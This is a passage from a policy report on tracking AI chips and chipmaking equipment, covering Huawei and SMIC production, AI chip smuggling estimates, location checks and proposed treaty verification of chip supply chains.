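In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without saying who had made its processor. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC had made the chip, the Kirin 9000s, with a 7 nm-class process. *A Chinese firm has begun manufacturing chipmaking machines* (Nusca, 2026) shows one of these chips, removed from a phone within days of the launch. TechInsights had already found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in 2022, in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been shipping for about a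 year.

A teardown is excellent evidence of how a factory made a chip, but it depends on the maker selling the product. A secret AI project would keep its chips in a guarded data centre, so investigators would need an informant or a thief to get one.

Huawei's factories were harder to identify. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that Huawei was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names. In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described a network of linked fabs whose owners were separate on paper. It pointed to a bridge that could carry wafers between two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, one of which was subject to stricter American controls than the other. A supplier could therefore have lawfully sold a machine to the less restricted fab, where it helped to make chips for the other.

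In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three plants in Guanlan, Shenzhen, where construction had begun in 2022. The newspaper linked one plant to Huawei and the others to the equipment maker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. The images showed the plants' size and location, but journalists needed inside sources to find out who was behind them and what they would make.

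American officials seem to have known about at least one of these companies earlier. Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* notes that the United States added SwaySure to its list of restricted firms in 2024. The date of a newspaper's satellite images therefore doesn't reliably show how quickly a government found out.

Huawei's alleged network concealed who controlled these fabs and what they were for, but not their existence, which would have been much harder to hide.

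The company behind China's domestic DUV machines was also on the public record for years. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company registered in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two state-owned shareholders. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Company and recruitment records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a start-up that began testing a DUV prototype in 2025. Reuters named Aishengna in July 2026, almost three years after it registered, and only after a source pointed to it.

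### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was worried that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML responded with a document stating that 314 machines were in operation and 26 had been decommissioned, none of them in China. The company said it could automatically detect when a machine lost its connection or behaved abnormally, and that customers could not move one without its help. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that a machine had reached China, because of its size and the work needed to ship and install it.

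Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could go into them. They refused to show the evidence, and would not say whether they had seen signs of a complete machine. ASML denied the shipments. People briefed on Lutnick's allegation described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister said in July that his government was not investigating it.

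China seems very unlikely to have a complete ASML EUV machine. ASML says it knows where all 340 are, and its staff would have had to help move one or fail to notice the move. The Shenzhen team is more likely to have individual EUV parts. ASML denies having shipped any component specially designed for EUV to China. That could be true even if the team has some, because another company could have supplied them. Some of The Economist's experts suspect ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

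Transport equipment is also ambiguous evidence, like the aluminium tubes in Iraq. Analysts would need its exact specifications to judge whether it fits only an EUV machine or could also carry a DUV one. The American officials have kept those details secret, so outsiders can't check their interpretation.

The dispute suggests that supplier records alone may not settle such questions. EUV machines are among the easiest industrial products to track, yet the American government doubted ASML's account, and the public had only the company's own count to weigh against classified evidence. An inspector with access to ASML's service logs and customers' fabs could check complete machines fairly easily, but would find loose components much harder to check.

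### What export controls do to visibility

China's new DUV machines may matter more to a secret chip project than its EUV prototype does. Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Standard. By comparison, ASML sells 20 immersion machines in about six weeks. The Chinese machine also needs more testing and remains far behind ASML's. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts the news with a forecast made only a month earlier by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which expected commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion machines in the mid-2030s. Plans for five machines in 2026 don't refute that forecast, but they show that small-scale production can begin long before commercial-scale production.

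Even five poor machines could be enough to produce a limited stock of chips. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents without EUV would take about 1.5 million exposures, based on the earlier estimate of 25,800 wafers with 60 exposures each. If each Chinese machine managed 1,500 exposures a day, a quarter of the pace assumed for an ASML machine, five of them would finish in about seven months. They would also have to align the repeated exposures accurately enough for 7 nm-class chips, and nobody outside the project has shown that they can.

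These machines still contain foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's flagship machine uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have been salvaged from old ASML machines, in which case an investigator could use Zeiss's sales records to trace them only as far as ASML. Salvaged lenses would be too scarce for China to equip a large industry, but a small project would need only a few sets.

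Nusca recounts a magazine editor's claim, posted on social media in 2025, that a Chinese firm had reverse-engineered an ASML machine and then apparently called ASML for technical support. If this happened, ASML's support staff learned of work that no customs office knew about. But the story rests on one post and deserves little weight.

Chinese fabs that switch to domestic machines drop out of foreign suppliers' records, as with domestic photoresist. China accounted for 23% of ASML's €8.4 billion in machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026). That is about €1.9 billion of equipment, and ASML has a record of each buyer.

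It is hard to say how much of this shift export controls have caused. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales, and China started its recruitment drive the following year. One of Reuters' sources said China wanted the United States completely out of its supply chains, an aim it might have pursued even without controls. But without them, Chinese fabs would have had little reason to buy unproven domestic machines. Fouquet warns that tighter controls would speed up Chinese rivals. He is not neutral, because ASML would lose sales, but his argument is plausible.

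The controls have also done much of what their supporters wanted. Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The delay gave outsiders more time to discover the EUV project before it could produce anything. Without the controls, China could have bought EUV machines for declared fabs and diverted some of the chips.

The Shenzhen project is good evidence that a state can't easily build an advanced supply chain from scratch without someone finding out years in advance. It needed foreign-trained engineers, scarce parts and a very long development period. China was still trying to develop EUV technology a year after the project was discovered, so discovery doesn't necessarily stop such a project. Building a prototype broke no agreement, so other countries had no right to inspect the laboratory and no agreed penalty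 to impose.

In late 2026, American legislators were considering a further measure, the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to adopt American-style controls and, according to The Economist, would restrict servicing, spare parts and software for the hundreds of ASML DUV machines already in China. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported on 30 November that Congress could pass it in December as part of the annual defence bill. With less servicing, more machines would break down and Chinese fabs would make fewer chips. ASML's engineers would also visit those fabs less often and know less about which machines were still running. The lost output would hurt China's commercial chip industry most, because a small secret project could get the remaining spare parts first.

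## How many AI chips have been diverted past export controls

A project that obtains finished AI chips doesn't have to make them, so it needs no lithography machine, photoresist or former ASML engineers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved them there. This smuggling is the best available test of whether chips can be tracked after sale in a supply chain dominated by one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC.

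### The documented cases

The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It covers allegations from 2024 and 2025 in court documents and investigative journalism, excluding failed attempts. The chips in these cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost 90% of that: 141,000 for Supermicro, an American server maker, and 111,000 for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Ten smaller cases make up the rest.

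In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a senior vice president of Supermicro, a sales manager and a contractor. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers worth $2.5 billion on the men's instructions and that many of the servers went on to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The prosecutors give a value for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say it was at least $510 million. The vice president has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro faces no charges.

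It is unclear what first alerted investigators, but the Commerce Department blocked shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment. That company had far too little space to run the servers it was buying. An honest audit would have exposed the mismatch, but the defendants allegedly set up dummy equipment for the auditors to count.

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged the company in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch's figure comes from the difference of about 50,000.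 Even with Nvidia's help, outsiders still disagree about whether those chips are missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

In a third large case, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, on 1 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. If each server held eight chips and that price was typical, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The charges cite payments of more than $176 million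 from two Malaysian companies, but it isn't clear whether bank records started the investigation or only supported it.

Earthmade does not appear on Epoch's list. Unless its servers are listed under another company's name, a fairly large operation stayed out of public view for about two years.

Some of the smaller buyers should have looked odd to a supplier. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a case from November 2025 in which four people allegedly sent hundreds of Nvidia chips and ten supercomputers to China. The front company was called Janford Realtor, and a property firm would have little use for a supercomputer. The shipments had reportedly begun in 2023.

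### From known cases to a total

Epoch estimated the total in two ways, one starting from chips leaving lawful channels and the other from the market for them inside China.

For the diversion estimate, the researchers first reduced the documented figure. They assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. They also assumed that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall. They then divided by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to light:

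total ≈ documented amount × share that is real and arrived / detection rate

Taking the middle of each range leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and multiplying by 80% reduces this to about 152,000. Epoch's central guess for the detection rate is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). The total varies greatly across that interval.

| Detection rate | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
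|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch's own calculation, which repeatedly draws random values for every input, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is close to the range in the table, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate, and Epoch based it partly on a sensible but untested analogy with tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which is detected. Epoch expects smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

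The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 distributors in the summer of 2024. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million, though Epoch treated both extremes as unlikely. It allowed for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch then added about a fifth for chips that never pass through such sellers, which brought the estimate to 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

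Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two estimates, one of chips diverted from lawful channels and one of chips reaching buyers, giving more weight to the first. Both measure the same quantity, because every smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels and then reach a buyer. Adding them would have risked double counting, since the same chip can appear in an American indictment and in a Chinese seller's stock, and Epoch could not work out how often this happened.

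Averaging the two estimates makes the result look more certain than either one alone. Its lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either method's lower bound. That would be justified if the methods' errors were independent, but both rely partly on the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, they would make up more than half of China's. The lower bound matters more for a covert project, because even 290,000 chips is nearly three times the hidden stock of 100,000 used as an example earlier. However, these chips went to many different buyers, so a government would have to gather them.

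### Other estimates

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is close to Epoch's figure, but the two estimates are not independent. The analyst started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch took its resale method from the same work.

SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate in November 2026. It put the restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. If all of it were B200s, a newer Nvidia chip rated at 1,000 watts, that would be 1.5 million chips, or over 3 million H100-equivalents. But SemiAnalysis has not published the mix of chips or explained how it converts them into power. If its figure includes power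 for cooling and the rest of the data centre, the number of chips would be lower. The estimate may also cover most of 2026, while Epoch's stops at the end of 2025.

Trade statistics can point to possible smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This $3.2 billion gap is not proof of smuggling, because countries sometimes record goods in transit differently. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. According to Diario TI, the research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips and identified 50 diverted shipments on several routes, worth about $13.4 million in total, or less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Customs data can therefore reveal a large flow some time afterwards without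 showing who has the chips.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. American rules had forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in 2020. The dies had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered them from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

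ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the number of illicitly made chips at three million. If each die has about a third of the H100's computing power, the chips would equal roughly a million H100s once packaged with memory. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips, and Epoch's list of cases doesn't include them.

This case is the hardest to reconcile with the supply-chain argument. TSMC, the chokepoint, printed every layer of these dies in its own declared fabs, using masks that showed the complete pattern, and still did not stop the order in time. As with Huawei's phone chip in 2023, the discovery depended on a product being on the market.

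The American rule of November 2026 requires any company not on an approved list to get a licence before making an AI chip at TSMC or a similar foundry. It also covers any Chinese design at the 14 nm generation or finer, whatever the chip is for. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had written a similar rule, but it had not been in effect or enforced. He has an interest in defending the earlier policy, but if he is right, the gap in the controls stayed open for more than a year after it was widely known.

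### Why a concentrated industry lost track of its chips

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) found that exporters and American officials had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export. An AI server can run for years without a visit from Nvidia, whereas ASML can locate its 340 EUV machines partly because they need its engineers and spare parts.

Epoch found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The buyers evidently disagreed with Nvidia, which refuses to support or repair smuggled hardware and argues that a data centre built from it is unlikely to succeed.

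Supply chain concentration helps only up to the first sale, because the chips then pass through many server makers, resellers and cloud companies. CNAS points out that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. McGuire says that, relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips. But many of those chips went into real data centres, so large orders from Southeast Asia were not proof of smuggling. Some of these data centres rented computing power to Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time.

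Enforcement was also weak. According to American press reports from 2024, a single export-control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China's earlier smuggling of American technology rarely led to penalties. Sellers earned money on every chip, wherever it ended up. In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept supplying customers after seeing evidence of diversion, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia says compliance is a top priority and that it helps law enforcement.

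No international inspectors were looking for these chips. Inspectors working under a treaty with full sales records and serious penalties should find more than a quarter of the missing chips. But the smugglers were less careful than a secret state programme would be. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertised online and talked to reporters. A government hiding its own stock would do neither, so the half of Epoch's evidence that comes from resale would not exist.

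In either case, detection may come too late. Epoch observes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept. The $510 million of Supermicro servers had allegedly left for China about ten months before the charges were announced, long enough to train a model. Authorities sometimes act before the whole shipment has gone. In a Taiwanese case reported by Tom's Hardware, 74 of 130 servers reached China.

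### Location checks at the end of 2026

Several proposals would make chips report where they are. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a signal within 2 milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the sender. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A chip in Beijing therefore can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, provided the reply comes from the chip itself and not from another device with a copy of its secret key. CNAS warns that existing commercial protections would need to be considerably stronger to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

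*The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports location checks on chips and says they are accurate to about 50 miles. It claims that the checks would need only a software update and that prototypes already run on the H100. Industry associations object that nobody has tested the method on a global scale.

No American law required location checks on chips at the start of December 2026, but the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. A House committee had passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to build in tracking technology. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Act would now direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced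 chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Human sources have often exposed secret programmes, so this could be as useful as the tracking.

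On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where chips are during a government audit. Nvidia gave no deadline. Customers install the software themselves, and before the new requirement most were free to refuse it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch's worldwide count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on generations newer than the H100.

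Even a perfect location check would show only that a chip had moved, not whether a registered data centre was training a forbidden model or who was renting the machines. If an operator disconnects a chip, it stops responding, and someone has to visit the building to find out why. Chips already smuggled into China would also stay hidden, because their owners have no reason to install the location-checking software.

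## Proposals for monitoring chip production under a treaty

Once a chip has left its maker, finding it depends largely on its owner's cooperation. A treaty could instead require each AI chip to be recorded at the fab and tracked until it is destroyed. Baker describes such a scheme in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, though he offers it as an illustration, not a recommendation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a similar scheme in its draft treaty. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Both schemes are designed for verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

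### Following a chip from the fab

Baker's scheme starts with a register, for which each state tells an international body what AI chips it has, where they are and which machines make them. Every chip has a unique identifier. Data-centre chips are allowed only in production plants, data centres, storerooms and destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector who found a large number anywhere else would therefore have found a violation, whatever the chips were being used for.

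Inspectors then visit the fabs and compare the rooms and machines with what the state has declared. They could count output by fitting instruments to the machines or their power supplies, and by stationing monitors at the gates to check what leaves.

Inspectors have to keep counting chips after the wafer is finished. The MIRI draft covers the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. The treaty's inspectorate would have to approve the move and could send someone to watch. States would also list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and update the list at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

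Baker would add cameras and GPS trackers to shipments. He also suggests that data centres and storerooms keep new chips for a minimum period, so that an operator can't explain a missing chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

These records might have exposed the TSMC dies in Huawei's processors much sooner, because the draft would have required every die that Sophgo ordered to end up in a declared cluster.

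Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip on the register. If they choose chips at random, Baker gives the number they must check as

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired chance of catching a violation, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number on the register. Suppose the register held the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, and 100,000 of them were missing. Checking about 460 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 10,000 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 4,650, which is still manageable.

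However, random checks work only for chips on the register, because inspectors can't ask to see a chip they don't know exists. The scheme therefore also has to detect unrecorded production.

### Production outside the count

The table lists Baker's checks for each of the three methods of secret production described earlier. The last column adds a weakness that the evidence in earlier sections suggests.

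| Method | Baker's checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Under-report a declared fab's output | Instruments on machines, records of material purchases, monitors at the gate | The fab can lie about its yield |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared fab | Inspections, comparison of the building with its plans, purchase records, monitors at the gate | Parts and machines arrive all the time for lawful reasons |
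| Build an undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites | Suppliers may be under the state's control |

Under-reporting yield looks the hardest to catch. Suppose a fab processes 16,000 wafers, each with 63 dies the size of the H100's, and reports a yield of 50% when the true figure is 60%. It would have about 100,000 unrecorded working processors. Because it would have bought no extra wafers or photoresist, neither its purchase records nor instruments that count wafers would reveal the discrepancy. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the testing stage, where the manufacturer learns which dies work, and then see the rejects destroyed.

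The idea of posting monitors at plant gates comes from arms control. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at designated plants could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Wafers are much easier to carry out than missiles. Each weighs about 130 grams, and a stock of 100,000 H100-class processors would require 3,200 of them. Together they would weigh about 400 kilograms, or 8 kilograms a week if removed over a year. Monitors at a plant that ships wafers every day would have to check small packages as well as trucks.

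Undeclared chipmaking machines are bulkier than chips and need servicing. Baker suggests putting cameras and gate monitors at the most centralised suppliers as well as at fabs. This would work well for EUV machines, because all of them come from ASML. It would work for DUV machines only if China's new manufacturer accepted the same monitoring as ASML and Nikon.

Satellites may show a secret fab being built, but inspectors can tell little about what a plant makes from the building alone, as with the Guanlan plants. Baker proposes to settle such doubts with challenge inspections, which are visits to a particular site that another state suspects.

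He tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. By his count, a state would have to get past at least five layers of checks to acquire and use a large number of chips at undeclared sites. He thinks some of these layers could each detect at least 90% of attempts. This estimate is his own judgement, supported by the record of similar methods in nuclear arms control. Nobody has measured a detection rate at a fab, and the yield example suggests that one false figure could defeat several checks together.

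### The MIRI and Oxford proposals

Article VI of the MIRI draft calls for production monitoring to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster, and to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. Under the article, a plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until they can, so a government gains nothing by arguing that inspection is impractical. If monitoring proved infeasible everywhere, the drafters would consider banning all new AI chips.

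The draft restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but any transfer of AI chip-making equipment would need the unanimous approval of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The draft's rationale is that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a fab can keep producing them for much longer. The rule is meant to guard against a country joining the treaty, building a chip industry and then leaving. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

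Much would depend on the missing definitions. The draft doesn't restrict transfers of "non-AI" advanced chip-making equipment between members, but immersion DUV machines could count as either AI or non-AI equipment. If the annex classed them as non-AI, a member could buy as many as it liked. If it classed them as AI equipment, China and the United States could each veto deliveries to the other's fabs.

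The drafters also write in one place that it is difficult to tell what a chip does from the outside, and in another that AI chips are easy to distinguish by their large memory and specialised circuits. Both can be true at different stages of production. A finished AI chip has stacks of memory beside the processor, which a bare wafer lacks, so an inspector at the fab would need to see the masks or the design.

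*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concentrates on what chips compute after installation. It also names ASML and TSMC as chokepoints and advises states to expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment that makes them. But the report describes limits to what anyone can learn from the chips themselves, because companies guard their designs and production methods closely and nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. An inspector could therefore count the chips but could not be sure that they had no hidden functions.

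For this reason, Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simpler devices outside the chip, such as network equipment that keeps a tamper-evident record of the data passing through it. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

The two proposals complement each other, since one tracks which chips exist and the other checks what they do. Both treat the supply chain as a good place to intervene, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both of them, as well as the 2024 report with Thiergart.

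### Whether to track chips or data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips. In 2024 they counted fewer than 20 fabs needed to make AI chips, and about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors checking data centres would spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, and their owners would object to inspections.

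The number of fabs to monitor depends on what the treaty covers. Most AI chips in 2025 came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which the MIRI draft suggests only two or three plants could run. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, which could mean more than 70 in total. A treaty that covered 7 nm-class production would require monitoring many of these, along with memory and packaging plants. That is still far fewer sites than there are large data centres.

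Distributed training strengthens the case for tracking chips. Commonly, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange corrections to keep the copies the same. Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres, and researchers have found ways to reduce data traffic between sites by exchanging corrections less often. Scher and Thiergart give an example with 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s and a load of only 6 megawatts. They think a state that already had the chips could hide each site.

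Harack and colleagues also assume that distributed training works with little loss, because they want their proposals to work even in difficult conditions. If distributed training worked badly, a state would have to put its chips in one enormous data centre, which would be much easier to notice.

Watching data centres could reveal chips even if their owner hid the purchase, because chips give off heat when they run. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, which infrared satellites can detect. More simply, analysts looking for secret nuclear plants look for roofs where snow doesn't settle. A large site also needs substations and transmission lines. A state could bury the lines, but the MIRI draft points out that the digging would take a long time and be visible from space.

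Their ratings of these methods for international inspectors appear below, beside the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required about three times as many. The power figures assume 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach the limit | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring |
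|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful |

These ratings are the drafters' untested estimates. If they are right, satellites would probably find a project that put everything in one place. But a single 6-megawatt site with 5,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in less than three days. Enforcing a limit that low would require inspectors to find clusters that satellites may miss.

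Dividing a project among many sites also creates a risk for the state, because any one site could reveal the project. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, outsiders would have a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Staff, suppliers or data links at that site might then lead investigators to the others.

More efficient chips will make power use a weaker clue. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, in three years new chips could match 100,000 H100s using about 32 megawatts instead of 130. A hidden project would benefit only if it could get the new chips, which production monitoring should make difficult. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, although they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

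### Secrecy and access

No state has accepted any of these schemes, and the MIRI draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Industrial secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem in fabs than in data centres. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would see little beyond the building's layout, the equipment and its connections. In a fab, the choice and arrangement of machines can reveal how the manufacturer makes its chips. The yield, which inspectors would need to detect under-reporting, is also a commercial secret. TSMC would be reluctant to share it with inspectors who might pass it to a competitor, and the United States has spent years trying to keep this kind of knowledge from China.

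A treaty could limit what inspectors learn by keeping them at the gate, using sealed instruments that report only totals, or choosing inspectors from neutral countries. Baker notes that inspectors verify nuclear agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles. For chips, though, less access would make a falsely reported yield harder to spot.

Inspections could also be expensive. Baker calculates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than or broadly similar to those of nuclear inspections. But he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and says that otherwise "costs could be much higher". Nuclear plants tend to shut down while inspectors take a full inventory. A fab has thousands of half-finished wafers at any time, so its owner would strongly resist a similar shutdown.

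Governments may refuse access even after signing a treaty. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the executive council approves challenge inspections, and decisions that the council initiates require consensus. If the consensus rule covers those inspections, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a separate problem because China does not recognise it as a state. The MIRI draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

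A government with evidence of a secret fab may also keep quiet rather than ask for an inspection because, as Harack and colleagues point out, revealing intelligence can expose its source.

### Chips made before monitoring begins

Baker reasons that any chip at an undeclared site must have come from secret production or from a declared site, so checks for secret production and for removals from declared sites should catch it. This holds only if the initial register of chips is complete. A state that left some chips off the register would not need to make or move any afterwards, and inspectors could find the unregistered chips only by searching for where they were kept.

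The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find and declare their clusters. Under its expected timeline, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing the smallest covered clusters under monitoring could take until the second year. Sales records would help, but governments could move chips and alter paperwork during the months or years of negotiations. Scher and Thiergart therefore urged governments to start tracking chips before any agreement existed, including resales of the H100 throughout 2025.

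Production monitoring should become more useful as old chips fail or fall behind newer ones. But in the first few years of a treaty, a state could allow inspectors into every fab it owned and still train a forbidden model on chips it had bought before signing.

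## Models of how much computing power could be hidden

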